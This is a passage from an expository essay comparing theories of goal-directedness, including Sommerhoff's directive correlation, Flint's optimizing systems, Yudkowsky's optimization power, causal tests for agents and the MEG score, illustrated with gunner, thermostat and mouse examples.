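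Ruffini also describes the *internal model principle*, which control engineers use where Conant and Ashby's theorem is too loose. In a linear system, a controller that must completely remove a certain class of disturbances, even when the system's properties vary a little, has to contain a copy of the process that generates them. A simple example is the thermostat that keeps adding heat until the error disappears. Steady cold weather stays the same from one hour to the next, and so does the thermostat's accumulated setting once the room is back at 20 degrees. "Model" has a definite meaning here, though Ruffini notes that there is no equally general result for nonlinear systems.

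### A goal from outside

Ashby's theorems describe what it takes to reach a goal that somebody has already chosen. In 1956 he wrote that before any discussion of regulation "we must know what is important and what is wanted", and that outside considerations settle this. For example, a refrigerating room has to be cold and an incubating room hot. He assigned the choice of target to a separate controller, whom the regulator obeys. A gunner who can aim in enough different ways could obey an order to hit a post 3 metres to the right of the target, whatever the wind.

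Sommerhoff's definition also needs a stated outcome, but he meant it to explain something about organisms, which a regulator's designer doesn't need to do. Virgo and colleagues explicitly treat the good set as something the observer imposes, and note that their definition of regulation is otherwise nearly symmetrical between agent and environment. The observer also decides which of the two is regulating the other.

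Ashby traced the goals of living things to natural selection, which has left organisms that tend to keep variables such as temperature and blood volume within the limits compatible with life. In his example of a mouse escaping from a cat, the good set G consists of the states in which we would still call the animal a living mouse. This gives organisms a goal without a designer, but the goal comes from biology and not from the theory of regulation, whose mathematics would also apply if G consisted of the states in which the mouse is dead.

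## Comparison with attractors and robust optimization

Sommerhoff and Ashby both start from a response that has to match something outside it. Another approach defines goal-directedness solely by where the whole system ends up. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) calls something an *optimizing system* if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, despite disturbances along the way. The larger set is the *basin of attraction*, a term from dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under a fixed rule. In that theory, the set that a system settles into is an *attractor*.

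### Flint's optimizing systems

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It holds an estimate x and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest when x² equals 2. With Flint's step size, each step replaces x with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and settles at about 1.41421 many steps later. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next step starts from the new number and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were overwritten this way.

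The basin is smaller than Flint describes, which is every number the computer can represent. Any positive starting estimate below about 15.8 leads to the square root of two. Starting from −1 leads to the negative root, and starting from 30 makes each step overshoot by more than the last. This fits Flint's observation that every basin has a rim beyond which the system no longer moves towards its target.

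A building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a plan is also an optimizing system. If somebody removes a few walls at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because moving a single ball changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water is not one either. The cap keeps the water in but does not return a molecule placed outside, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target.

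Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. *Robustness* is how many ways, and how far, one can disturb the system without changing where it ends up. *Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot has high duality because it is separate from the vase, and high retargetability because altering a few memory cells would make it move the vase somewhere else.

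Flint also counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. If we add a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom, the ball will get there even if somebody builds a barrier across the slope. Flint places the two systems on a continuum of robustness, whereas Sommerhoff's independence requirement separates them.

A review posted below Flint's essay objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin can't stop it from reaching the target, so the definition reduces to the ordinary definition of an attractor. That is right for a single disturbance, but a series of disturbances can keep a system from reaching its target even if each would be harmless alone. For example, if somebody resets the estimate to 1 after every step, the program never gets past 1.004.

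The same reviewer says that Flint leaves out learning. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, while a bacterium or a warming climate only follows its course in this one. The gunner in the crosswind does learn a little, by finding out which of four winds is blowing. But we can also treat the wind as part of the starting state, which makes the four worlds four points in one basin. Learning is therefore easier to fit into Flint's scheme than the reviewer suggests, though the scheme doesn't single it out.

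Some readers objected to judging a system by how much larger its basin is than its target. Adding ten switches that all flip to "off" after one step multiplies the number of states in the basin by 1,024 but adds none to the target, so the system seems to become a far stronger optimizer. Sommerhoff's second condition rules out such additions because it requires any change in C to change both the response and the environment, and the switches affect neither.

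Later work has moved away from a fixed target set. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks all the states of a system from worse to better and defines optimization as movement up the ranking. Getting closer to the best states therefore counts, even if the system never reaches them. Altair still counts space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater as optimization, because somebody who couldn't see the landscape would be surprised to find them all in one place. *Defining optimization* treats simple attractors as "boring" cases that most definitions include, although people usually reserve the word "optimization" for something surprising or impressive.

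### Translating one definition into the other

Let x be the complete state of the gunner, the gun, the wind and the target at t0, and let φ(x) be the state that it has turned into by t2. If we change the value of C and nothing else, we get one starting state x(C) for each value. Sommerhoff's requirement that every resulting pair succeed then becomes

φ(x(C)) is in G for every C in the variation range,

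where G is the set of states in which the focal condition holds.

All these starting states belong to the set of states that lead to G by t2. That set usually contains many others, such as states in which the gunner stands slightly to one side. The variation range picks out a slice of the set in which only C varies. For the gun in the crosswind, the slice has four points, which differ only in the wind.

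Sommerhoff's definition and the basin account both require that a range of starting states that did not occur would have led to the same end. In this sense, Sommerhoff anticipated the basin account by 70 years.

Neither Flint nor Samengo (2017) cites Sommerhoff. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo also defines goal-directed behaviour by many starting states and one end. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* lists eleven earlier works that describe goals as attractors, in fields from philosophy to robotics, none of them by Sommerhoff. Two of the people on the list did know his work. Waddington had reviewed *Analytical Biology*, and Turvey had used its scheme in a theory of learning. That doesn't show that either of them got the idea of an attractor from Sommerhoff, since mathematicians already had it. One reader of Flint's essay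 did notice that it resembles 1950s work inspired by Wiener.

Going from a basin to a directive correlation takes more work, because we have to supply what Flint leaves out. We need to choose a moment t1, divide the system into a response and an environment, then check the four conditions and find a separate mechanism for the response. We can do this for the robot in the valley. C is the place where somebody builds the barrier, E is where the ball gets stuck, and R is where the robot goes to lift the ball over.

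Not everything that Flint counts as an optimizing system can be divided into R and E. A tree grows to its full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump, but Flint finds no separate optimizing and optimized parts in it. We could still find directive correlations inside the tree. For example, its roots grow towards water, and roots that reach water in one patch of soil would miss it in another. But no single division into R and E covers the growth of the whole tree.

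### A basin without a match, and a match without a basin

A ball in a bowl shows that a system can have a basin of attraction without directive correlation. The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl, but it has no response that is independent of its position.

The gunner who fires once shows that the reverse is also false. Suppose the aim is right for the wind, but halfway to the target a gust pushes the shell 3 metres to the right. The aim was directively correlated with the drift as it stood when the gun fired, but the shell still lands 3 metres to the right because nothing in the system reacts to what happens afterwards.

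Sommerhoff's strict fourth condition guarantees some fragility. If something knocks the gun from one of its four settings to another just before it fires, the shot misses. In a basin of attraction, by contrast, the neighbouring states at t1 would also have led to the target.

A thermostat nevertheless satisfies both definitions. We imagine the heater stuck at one output when we test whether other pairings of heater output and outside temperature would fail, but we leave the thermostat running when we test whether the house has a basin. Suppose a fault briefly turns the heater down to 2 kilowatts when the house needs 6. The house starts to cool, and the thermostat turns the heater up again. The house would have become too cold if the heater had stayed at 2 kilowatts.

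The shell in flight gets none of the feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required of purposeful behaviour. But the gunner gets signals from the target by looking at it before firing, so whether the shot has feedback depends on whether we count aiming as part of the behaviour.

Some computer programs, like the gunner, have no running estimate that anyone could disturb. For example, a program can find the lowest point of a function by solving an equation. Readers of Flint's essay pointed out that this is still optimization in the ordinary sense. Directive correlation handles such programs easily. Suppose a program looks up the square root of whatever number a user types. C is the number typed, E is the number in the question and R is the answer. A correct answer requires R² = E, so the answer to one question is wrong for every other.

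### Events and lasting states

A system stays in its attractor once it gets there, unlike a hit, which happens at one moment. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, builds this permanence into a simple model of goal-seeking, in which each individual jumps at random from state to state until it lands in its goal, then remains there forever. Butterfield concedes that this hardly deserves the names "control" or "feedback", but says that a more detailed model could include them.

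A gun could work in the same way. It picks one of the four aims at random, fires, and repeats until it hits. In a steady wind this takes four shots on average. Every start leads to a hit. The wind does not affect how the gun picks each aim, but it determines the aim at which the gun stops, which is the one that hits. The gun therefore shows a directive correlation over the whole series of shots but not within any single shot.

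We can often turn an event into a state by describing its lasting effect. For example, a target hit by a shell still has a hole in it afterwards. This doesn't help with the frictionless pendulum, which reaches its lowest point exactly on time and then swings past it. It also doesn't make a shot robust, because a gust in mid-flight can still prevent the hole.

Barandiaran and Rama raise several objections to equating a goal with an attractor. If whatever state a system ends up in is its goal, the system can never fail to reach it. Every animal eventually dies, so death would be its main goal. And people stop pursuing a goal once they reach it, so a satisfied goal no longer attracts anything.

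Flint can partly answer the problem of death because he allows a time limit on the tendency and requires the target to be small. A mouse's atoms can be arranged in far more ways as a dead mouse, or as scattered gas, than as a living one. Sommerhoff avoids all three problems by making the focal condition an outcome that we specify in advance. The system can fail to reach that outcome, as when a gunner misses, and it need not stay there if it succeeds. However, his definition does not tell us which outcome to specify.

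Barandiaran and Rama keep the attractor but let it change. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which deforms under the ball's weight as the ball moves. They treat a goal as a temporary shape of the sheet, and reaching the goal changes that shape. They also require the agent to compensate for disturbances or try other means while it acts, and to respond to failure by persisting, adjusting or giving up. For example, someone who wants ginger ale and finds none in the refrigerator looks in the pantry and then goes out to a shop. The gunner who fires once can do none of this while the shell is in flight, though a gunner with more shells could.

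### Repeating the correlation

A gunner who could steer the shell would be much less vulnerable to gusts. Suppose a missile flies for ten seconds and can steer once a second. Let x(k) be its distance off course after k seconds, u(k) the correction it then makes, and w(k) the push it gets from the wind during the next second. Its distance off course a second later is

x(k + 1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

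If the missile always steers by u(k) = −x(k), the first two terms cancel and only w(k) remains. Each second then contains a small directive correlation. C is the distance off course at the start of that second, E is how far off course the missile would stay without steering, R is the correction, and G is the state in which R and E cancel. R and E are independent because the fins could steer by any amount at any distance off course.

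Suppose the wind can push the missile in an unpredictable direction at up to 1 metre per second.

| Steering | Largest possible miss after ten seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 10 m |
| Corrects half the error every second | Just under 2 m |
| Corrects the whole error every second | 1 m |
| Corrects the whole error every tenth of a second | 0.1 m |

Ten gusts in the same direction add up if the missile cannot steer, but if it fully corrects after each gust, only the last one contributes to the miss. The worst miss therefore depends on how far the wind can push the missile between corrections. As that interval gets shorter, the series of separate correlations approaches a continuous pull towards the target, as in a basin of attraction.

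This basin is limited in size and shrinks as time runs out. If the missile can move sideways by at most 2 metres per second, then in still air it can correct an error of up to 20 metres with ten seconds left, but only 2 metres with one second left. An ordinary gunner cannot correct any error after firing.

Repetition also protects the missile only against disturbances it can both sense and counter. A broken fin or a loose wire in the sensor can end the correlation. Flint's measure of duality describes the same imbalance. A robot can cope when somebody moves its vase, but minor damage to the robot itself may stop it.

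### Optimization power in bits

In the article that Flint contrasts with his own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ignores the path to the outcome and asks how improbable such a good outcome would have been without optimization. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of weighting them. If p is the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power is

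−log₂ p bits.

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least as good, so p is 1/4.

The gun in the crosswind gives the same number, 2 bits for a hit, because a randomly chosen aim has a one-in-four chance of hitting. But the gun jammed at −3 also scores 2 bits when the wind happens to be 1. Yudkowsky's measure applies to a single outcome, so it doesn't distinguish the gunner from the jammed gun on the one occasion when both hit.

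The difference appears when we average over the four winds. The next table compares each result with a random choice among the four aims. For the middle column, we only rank hits above misses, while for the last column we rank every shot by its distance from the centre.

| | Average bits, hits and misses only | Average bits, ranked by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Competent gunner | 2 | 2 |
| Gun jammed at −3 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
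| Random aimer | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Even the random aimer gets a positive average score, because lucky shots add bits and no shot subtracts any. A positive average is therefore not evidence of optimization by itself, and we need to compare it with the average expected by chance.

Bits of optimization power also differ from the information in Ashby's law of requisite variety. The beginner who corrects in the wrong direction has 2 bits of that information but hits the target only in still air, and so averages 0.5 bits of optimization power if we count only hits and misses.

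The score depends heavily on what we think would have happened otherwise. With 100 possible aims instead of four, and only one right, the same hit would score 6.6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which can describe what we would expect if nobody acted. Suppose the gun would have stayed at 0 without the gunner. If we don't know which of the four winds is blowing, the default chance of a hit is one in four, and a hit scores 2 bits. If we know that the wind is 1, the default chance is zero, and the same hit scores infinitely many bits.

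Sommerhoff's variation range has its own measurement problems, but it doesn't depend on our knowledge in this way. A gunner can cope with four winds whether or not we know which one is blowing. Yudkowsky, however, was measuring how strongly an outcome suggests that an optimizer was at work, and our prior expectations ought to matter for that purpose.

Yudkowsky comes closer to Sommerhoff in his account of when it is useful to describe something as an optimizer. The description becomes useful when we can disturb a system so much that we can no longer predict its intermediate steps, yet can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is robustness from the point of view of someone predicting the system. We don't need to say that a coin "wants" to land heads just because it always does.

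### Where the starting information goes

When a system reaches the same end from many different starts, nobody can tell from the end where it started. The four winds have 2 bits of uncertainty, and the competent gunner's landing point has none. But Samengo points out that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present must determine the past. Information about the start that disappears from one part of the world must therefore be in another part.

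In the gunner example, the angle of the gun contains much of the information about the wind, because Sommerhoff's strict fourth condition matches each aim with only one wind. The response therefore preserves the same variation that has disappeared from the outcome.

If the gunner returns the gun to zero between shots, its angle no longer shows the last wind, and that information must pass into heat and other small motions. Samengo concludes that anything that pursues goals repeatedly must take in something ordered and give off something disordered. An animal does this by turning sugar and oxygen into carbon dioxide, water and heat.

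A ball settling in a bowl with friction also loses information about where it started, which passes into the random motion of molecules in the bowl and the air. Without friction it would roll back and forth forever. Samengo's condition therefore applies to the ball as much as to the gunner, so it cannot replace the independence requirement.

Reversible laws create a difficulty for Flint, who defines an optimizing system as physically closed. Under such laws, a large set of complete states in a closed system can't shrink into a smaller one. We see convergence only because we track the ball's position and ignore the molecules. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, somebody forces a switch to 1 without knowing whether it was at 0 or 1. This requires getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but nobody minds what happens to the photon. A basin in Flint's sense therefore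 requires choosing which variables to follow, though not which part is the agent.

Samengo draws a stronger conclusion from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass to the left but not to the right, until all the gas is on the left. If we count only the gas as our system, it reaches the same final state from any starting state, and so appears to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon and its memory, no information has been lost and the entropy has stayed the same. Samengo infers that observers create agents by deciding where to draw the boundaries.

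Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, likewise argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. But the choice of a boundary doesn't settle the result. If we track only the wind and the landing point, four possible winds lead to one landing point with the competent gunner and to four with the jammed gun, whatever the observer hopes to find. Samengo also says that a single journey doesn't show that a car is driving itself, because we would need to vary the starting place and the traffic. That test has an objective answer once we define what counts as the car.

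Samengo's other claim, that any fall in entropy allows us to ascribe a goal, is too broad. Water loses entropy when it freezes, so a freezing pond would have the goal of becoming ice. Samengo adds that observers ascribe goals only when doing so helps them predict something and they have no simpler explanation. That excludes the pond, but it makes the distinction depend on what is convenient for the observer, whereas Sommerhoff wanted it to depend on the systems themselves.

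### What the division into system and environment adds

Flint drops the division mainly because it leads to questions without good answers. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for that person's income, since nobody can earn money without a liver. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

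Sommerhoff's scheme gives a more useful answer for the liver. When somebody's blood sugar falls, the liver releases more sugar, and the amount has to fit what the rest of the body is using. This is a directive correlation in respect of steady blood sugar. A person also needs a liver to earn money, but the liver doesn't change its activity when a better job becomes available. It therefore has no directive correlation with the job market in respect of income, and is not directed towards earning money.

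The undivided view also has advantages. It covers the tree, and it treats damage inside a system the same way as a disturbance from outside. Sommerhoff can describe internal repair by letting one part of an organism serve as the environment of another, but he has to do so separately for each pair of parts. To establish a basin, we need only disturb the whole system and see where it goes, without knowing how the response and the environment each depend on an earlier variable.

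We lose the distinction between the ball and the thermostat. Flint could try to recover it through retargetability. Turning a thermostat's dial slightly makes the house settle at a different temperature, while no microscopic change will make a ball settle halfway up the side of its bowl. Retargetability and directive correlation often agree, because a small change can reset a separate mechanism for the response. But they can disagree. A gun with gears cut for a single target could correct for every wind, making its aim directively correlated with the drift, and still be very hard to point at another target.

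One can also combine the two approaches by measuring the basin twice, first with the response running and then with it held fixed. With a working thermostat and a 6-kilowatt heater, the house settles at 20 degrees whenever the outside temperature is between −10 and 20. With the heater stuck at 4 kilowatts, it does so only at an outside temperature of 0. The house still recovers from an open window on such a day, so that part of its robustness doesn't come from the thermostat, but its ability to settle at 20 degrees at the other outside temperatures does. The ball has no separate response to hold fixed, and a tree has so many that stopping them all would kill it.

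## Which outcome counts as the goal

Sommerhoff's definition leaves the choice of focal condition, the outcome that counts as the goal, to whoever applies it. Suppose a house drifts away from 20 degrees whenever its heater is held at one output. This shows that the house depends on its thermostat to keep it at 20 degrees. It doesn't single out 20 degrees as the thermostat's goal, because the same experiment would give the same result for anything that depends on the temperature, such as dough in the kitchen rising on time.

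### Side effects of a hit

Suppose the gunner in the crosswind fires at a small steel plate that rings whenever a shot hits it. Of the 16 pairs of aim and drift, four result in a hit, and the same four make the plate ring. The function F is therefore zero for the same pairs whether G is the hit or the ring, and all four conditions hold for both. If nearby crows always fly off when the plate rings, the gunner's aim is also directively correlated with the drift in respect of scaring crows.

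Requiring other pairings to fail to produce the goal rules out the bang of the gun, since all 16 pairs produce it. But when several effects always occur together, this requirement can't identify which of them is the goal.

Biologists face a similar choice when they say what a trait is for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that calling one effect "the" function of a trait is partly a convention about how to divide a long causal chain, and that the same is probably true of goals. Several twentieth-century philosophers, including Morton Beckner and Larry Wright, insisted that functions and goals are different. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. He thought their goal was to keep the light around them steady, which one could establish with artificial lamps, while the function was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the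 benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that the goal and the function can differ.

A lamp helps identify the goal because it changes the light without changing the oxygen or the predators. If the plankton follow the lamp, they keep their light steady even when the movement no longer brings its usual benefit. This suggests the rule that the goal is the outcome the system achieves over the widest range of circumstances. If somebody glues felt to the steel plate, the gunner's shots still hit it but no longer make it ring, so under this rule the hit is a better candidate for the goal than the ringing. The felt isn't a value of C, since it changes neither the aim nor the drift. Applying the rule therefore requires comparing circumstances that are held fixed in Sommerhoff's definition.

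But the rule can favor an effect even earlier than the hit. If somebody pulls the plate away just after the gun fires, the shell misses it but still passes through the point where it stood, so by this rule passing through that point is a better candidate for the goal than hitting the plate. Each later step in a causal chain can fail in ways that the earlier steps can't, so the earliest effect tends to have the widest range. The rule would also be wrong about a fairground gunner who gets a prize for every ring and doesn't care about hits.

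### Any two effects of one cause

The choice of G causes more trouble when nobody is aiming at anything. In the case of the barometer and the storm, the needle doesn't move in order to agree with the weather, but it meets the definition if we choose that agreement as G. Let C be the air pressure, R the position of the needle and E the weather a few hours later. The pressure could have been different, and a different pressure would have changed both the needle and the weather. Each pressure produces a needle position and weather that agree, and any other pairing of the two would disagree. The needle also meets the independence requirement and has a separate mechanism, because we can turn it by hand or jam it without affecting the storm.

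The same trick works for any two effects of a common cause, provided that each takes a different value for every value of that cause. We can then work backwards from the environment to the value of C that produced it, written e⁻¹(E), and define

F(R, E) = R − r(e⁻¹(E)).

This is zero for every pair that actually arises. For a response to C and an environment that goes with C′, it equals r(C) − r(C′), which is not zero. Requiring mismatched pairs to fail therefore doesn't help, because we defined G so that they do. *Final models* uses the stock example of hot weather as a common cause that raises both ice-cream sales and the number of shark attacks. If each temperature fixed the number of each, ice-cream sales would be directively correlated with shark attacks with respect to keeping the two in step.

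Sommerhoff's scheme does contain an answer, because the focal condition (G) is a later event that the response (R) and the environment (E) cause together. The gunner's aim and the drift cause the shell to land at the centre, but the needle and the storm don't cause their agreement, which is just the fact that their values match. If we require R and E to jointly cause G, such agreement no longer counts as a goal.

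This is a good answer, but it has an easy counterexample. Suppose a householder looks at the barometer in the morning and the sky in the afternoon, and puts a tick in a notebook if they agree. The tick comes later, and the needle and the weather jointly cause it. The needle is therefore directively correlated with the weather with respect to producing ticks, but recording the agreement can't have given the barometer a goal.

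### Reading a correlation as an aim

*Causal models*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, help show what has gone wrong. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the other variables' rules unchanged. In the gunner's diagram, arrows run from the wind to the aim and the drift, and from both of those to the hit. In the barometer's, they run from the pressure to the needle and the weather, and from both of those to the tick. The two diagrams have the same shape, so the difference between the gunner and the barometer must be something the diagrams leave out.

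In *Final models*, the analyst adds the goal by hand by marking one variable as an action, removing the arrows leading into it, and reversing the arrow between the action and the effect that the agent supposedly intends. The reversed arrow means that the agent acts for the sake of the effect, while physical causation still runs from the action to the effect. Each proposed goal then allows only some of the physically possible combinations. In the heated room example, the goals allow the following combinations.

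| Weather | Heating | Room | Bill | Always warm | Never hot | Never cold | Low bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | Low | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good | Off | Warm | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | On | Warm | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | On | Hot | High | No | No | Yes | No |

A correlation between the weather and the heating suggests that somebody is controlling the room's temperature, but other goals can produce it too. For example, a resident who hates the sound of rain might turn on a noisy heater to drown it out. *Final models* calls this problem "finalistic confounding". In one of its examples, somebody opens a window, which lets in fresh air and also cools the room. Finding out which effect the person wanted takes data from many rooms in different seasons. When it is warmer outside than inside, for instance, a person who wants fresh air will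 still open the window, but a person who wants to cool down will not.

The method also assumes that the marked variable is an action. An analyst who marked the barometer's needle as an action would find it correlated with the weather and could conclude that the needle was aiming at ticks. *Final models* accepts that the analyst decides what counts as an action, and that the method explains actions without identifying them.

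### Changing what an action does

A more demanding test is to change the effects of the action and see whether the system responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. A company that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

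This test excludes the barometer. If the householder starts ticking the notebook when the needle and the weather disagree, the needle moves as before. But a gunner who learns that the prize now goes to shots landing 3 metres to the right will change aim.

Sommerhoff's definition depends on what would have happened if C had been different and F, the relation between each pair and the outcome, had stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues change F. A gunner who switches to the heavier shells, which drift less, passes their test only by learning the new correction. In Sommerhoff's terms, their test checks for the slower correlation that produces the rule as well as the correlation within each shot.

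Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps from repeated trials, since no animal can adapt to something it has no way of noticing.

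The mouse's choice affects both its position and whether it gets the cheese, so adaptation alone doesn't show which of these it wants. Kenton and colleagues therefore change the setup so that whether the mouse gets the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. A mouse that cared about its position only as a means to the cheese then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. If it still adapts, it cares about its position for its own sake.

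The same experiment can show whether the gunner's goal is to hit the plate or to hear it ring. We glue felt to the plate, tell the gunner that it will no longer ring, and then supply the heavier shells. A gunner who wants to hit the plate has to learn the new correction, while one who wants to hear it ring has no reason to. Neither the requirement that mismatched pairs fail nor the preference for the widest range could reliably distinguish these goals.

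An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have wired it differently. They say the same of most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts when the program's actions have different effects, but the finished program usually doesn't. The drawback is that a system's goal then depends largely on its origin, whereas Sommerhoff wanted a definition that applies to the thermostat as it now stands.

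Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best available response to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any definite rule connecting a variable to its causes. A real gunner might relearn the correction out of professional pride, and the test would then suggest that the gunner wanted to hit the plate. The diagram must also contain the right variables. If the ring were left out, the hit would be the last effect in the diagram, and the procedure would label it the goal even for the gunner at the fairground. Tom Everitt, who also worked on the procedure, wrote in a comment on zac_kenton's post about the work that its main value lies in clarifying concepts and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms follow.

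### Scoring a proposed goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is trying to achieve that outcome.

To calculate it, we give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how desirable it would be. We then need to know how somebody with that goal would behave at each level of competence. For a single decision, MacDermott and colleagues use a model that chooses each action with a probability proportional to

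exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is zero, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. Among all ways of behaving that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. We choose the β that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare its predictions with those of pure chance. With n available actions, the score is the average of

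log(probability the model gave to the action taken) − log(1/n).

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, while predicting at chance gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (one bit), the maximum for a choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because a model with a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

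The jammed gun and the random aimer each averaged 0.5 bits of optimization power when we counted only hits and misses. The table gives the gunners' MEG in bits, with hits as the proposed goal, and shows what this score adds to the measure of optimization power.

| | All four winds equally common | Wind of 1 on nine days out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Competent gunner | 2 | 2 |
| Gun jammed at −3 | 0 | 1.37 |
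| Random aimer | 0 | 0 |

When the winds are equally common, MEG separates the competent gunner from the other two completely. But when one wind prevails, the jammed gun gets more than two-thirds of the maximum score. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that actually occur, and in most of them the jammed gun does what a gunner would do. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that calculating the score after interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, could address it.

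MEG also can't distinguish the hit from the ring as the goal. Suppose the plate is faulty and rings for only one hit in ten. Aiming well then produces a tenth as many rings as hits, but multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score, so the gunner still gets 2 bits for ringing the plate. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the earlier outcome scores at least as high, provided that we consider every possible way of valuing the two. They regard this as useful because evidence of a goal for next week will already be there tomorrow. But in such a chain the end never scores higher than the means, which is also true of the widest range.

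A system can also score well for a contrived goal. The barometer's needle scores zero for the weather, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can score above zero for an outcome it can't affect. But the needle affects the ticks in the notebook. If it has two positions and always matches the weather, it scores one bit for producing ticks, as much as a mouse that always gets the cheese. The jammed gun scores the full 2 bits if the proposed goal is to point at −3. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we can assign those actions any values we like, so they recommend leaving a system's actions out of its proposed goals.

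They tested the measure on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right while avoiding a cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes it a square too far towards the top row. It receives 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour for each version. They scored this behaviour against the actual rewards, and also used a small neural network to search for the goal that best explained it. The scores are in the formula's natural units, summed over many moves.

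| Size of goal region (squares) | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal region, the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looks as if those squares were its only goal. This narrower goal scores nearly twice as high as the rewards that actually produced the behaviour. An agent is less likely to do well at a narrow goal by chance, so its success counts as stronger evidence. In the first row, the search found no goal that scored as well as the actual rewards, which can happen because the method guarantees only a lower limit on the best score.

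In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When 10 per cent of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 against the actual rewards and 26.1 against the best goal found. In the model, serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, but this agent was equally likely to make either, which probably explains part of the gap. At 90 per cent, both scores were below 0.1. The measure therefore worked well for detecting behaviour with hardly any goal in it, but a high score did not identify the goal the agent had been following.

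### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that results like these show how well a model fits a system rather than a goal the system has. They first point out that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and it may want it now or for later. We can always add another detail to the description and get a different goal that fits the same behaviour.

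Tugby discusses an older version of this problem, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1963. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird. Even if the cat would have chased a mouse that appeared, this doesn't settle which goal it had, because it would probably have chased a small bird too, and perhaps a clockwork toy. Each of these trials would rule out some descriptions of the goal and leave many others.

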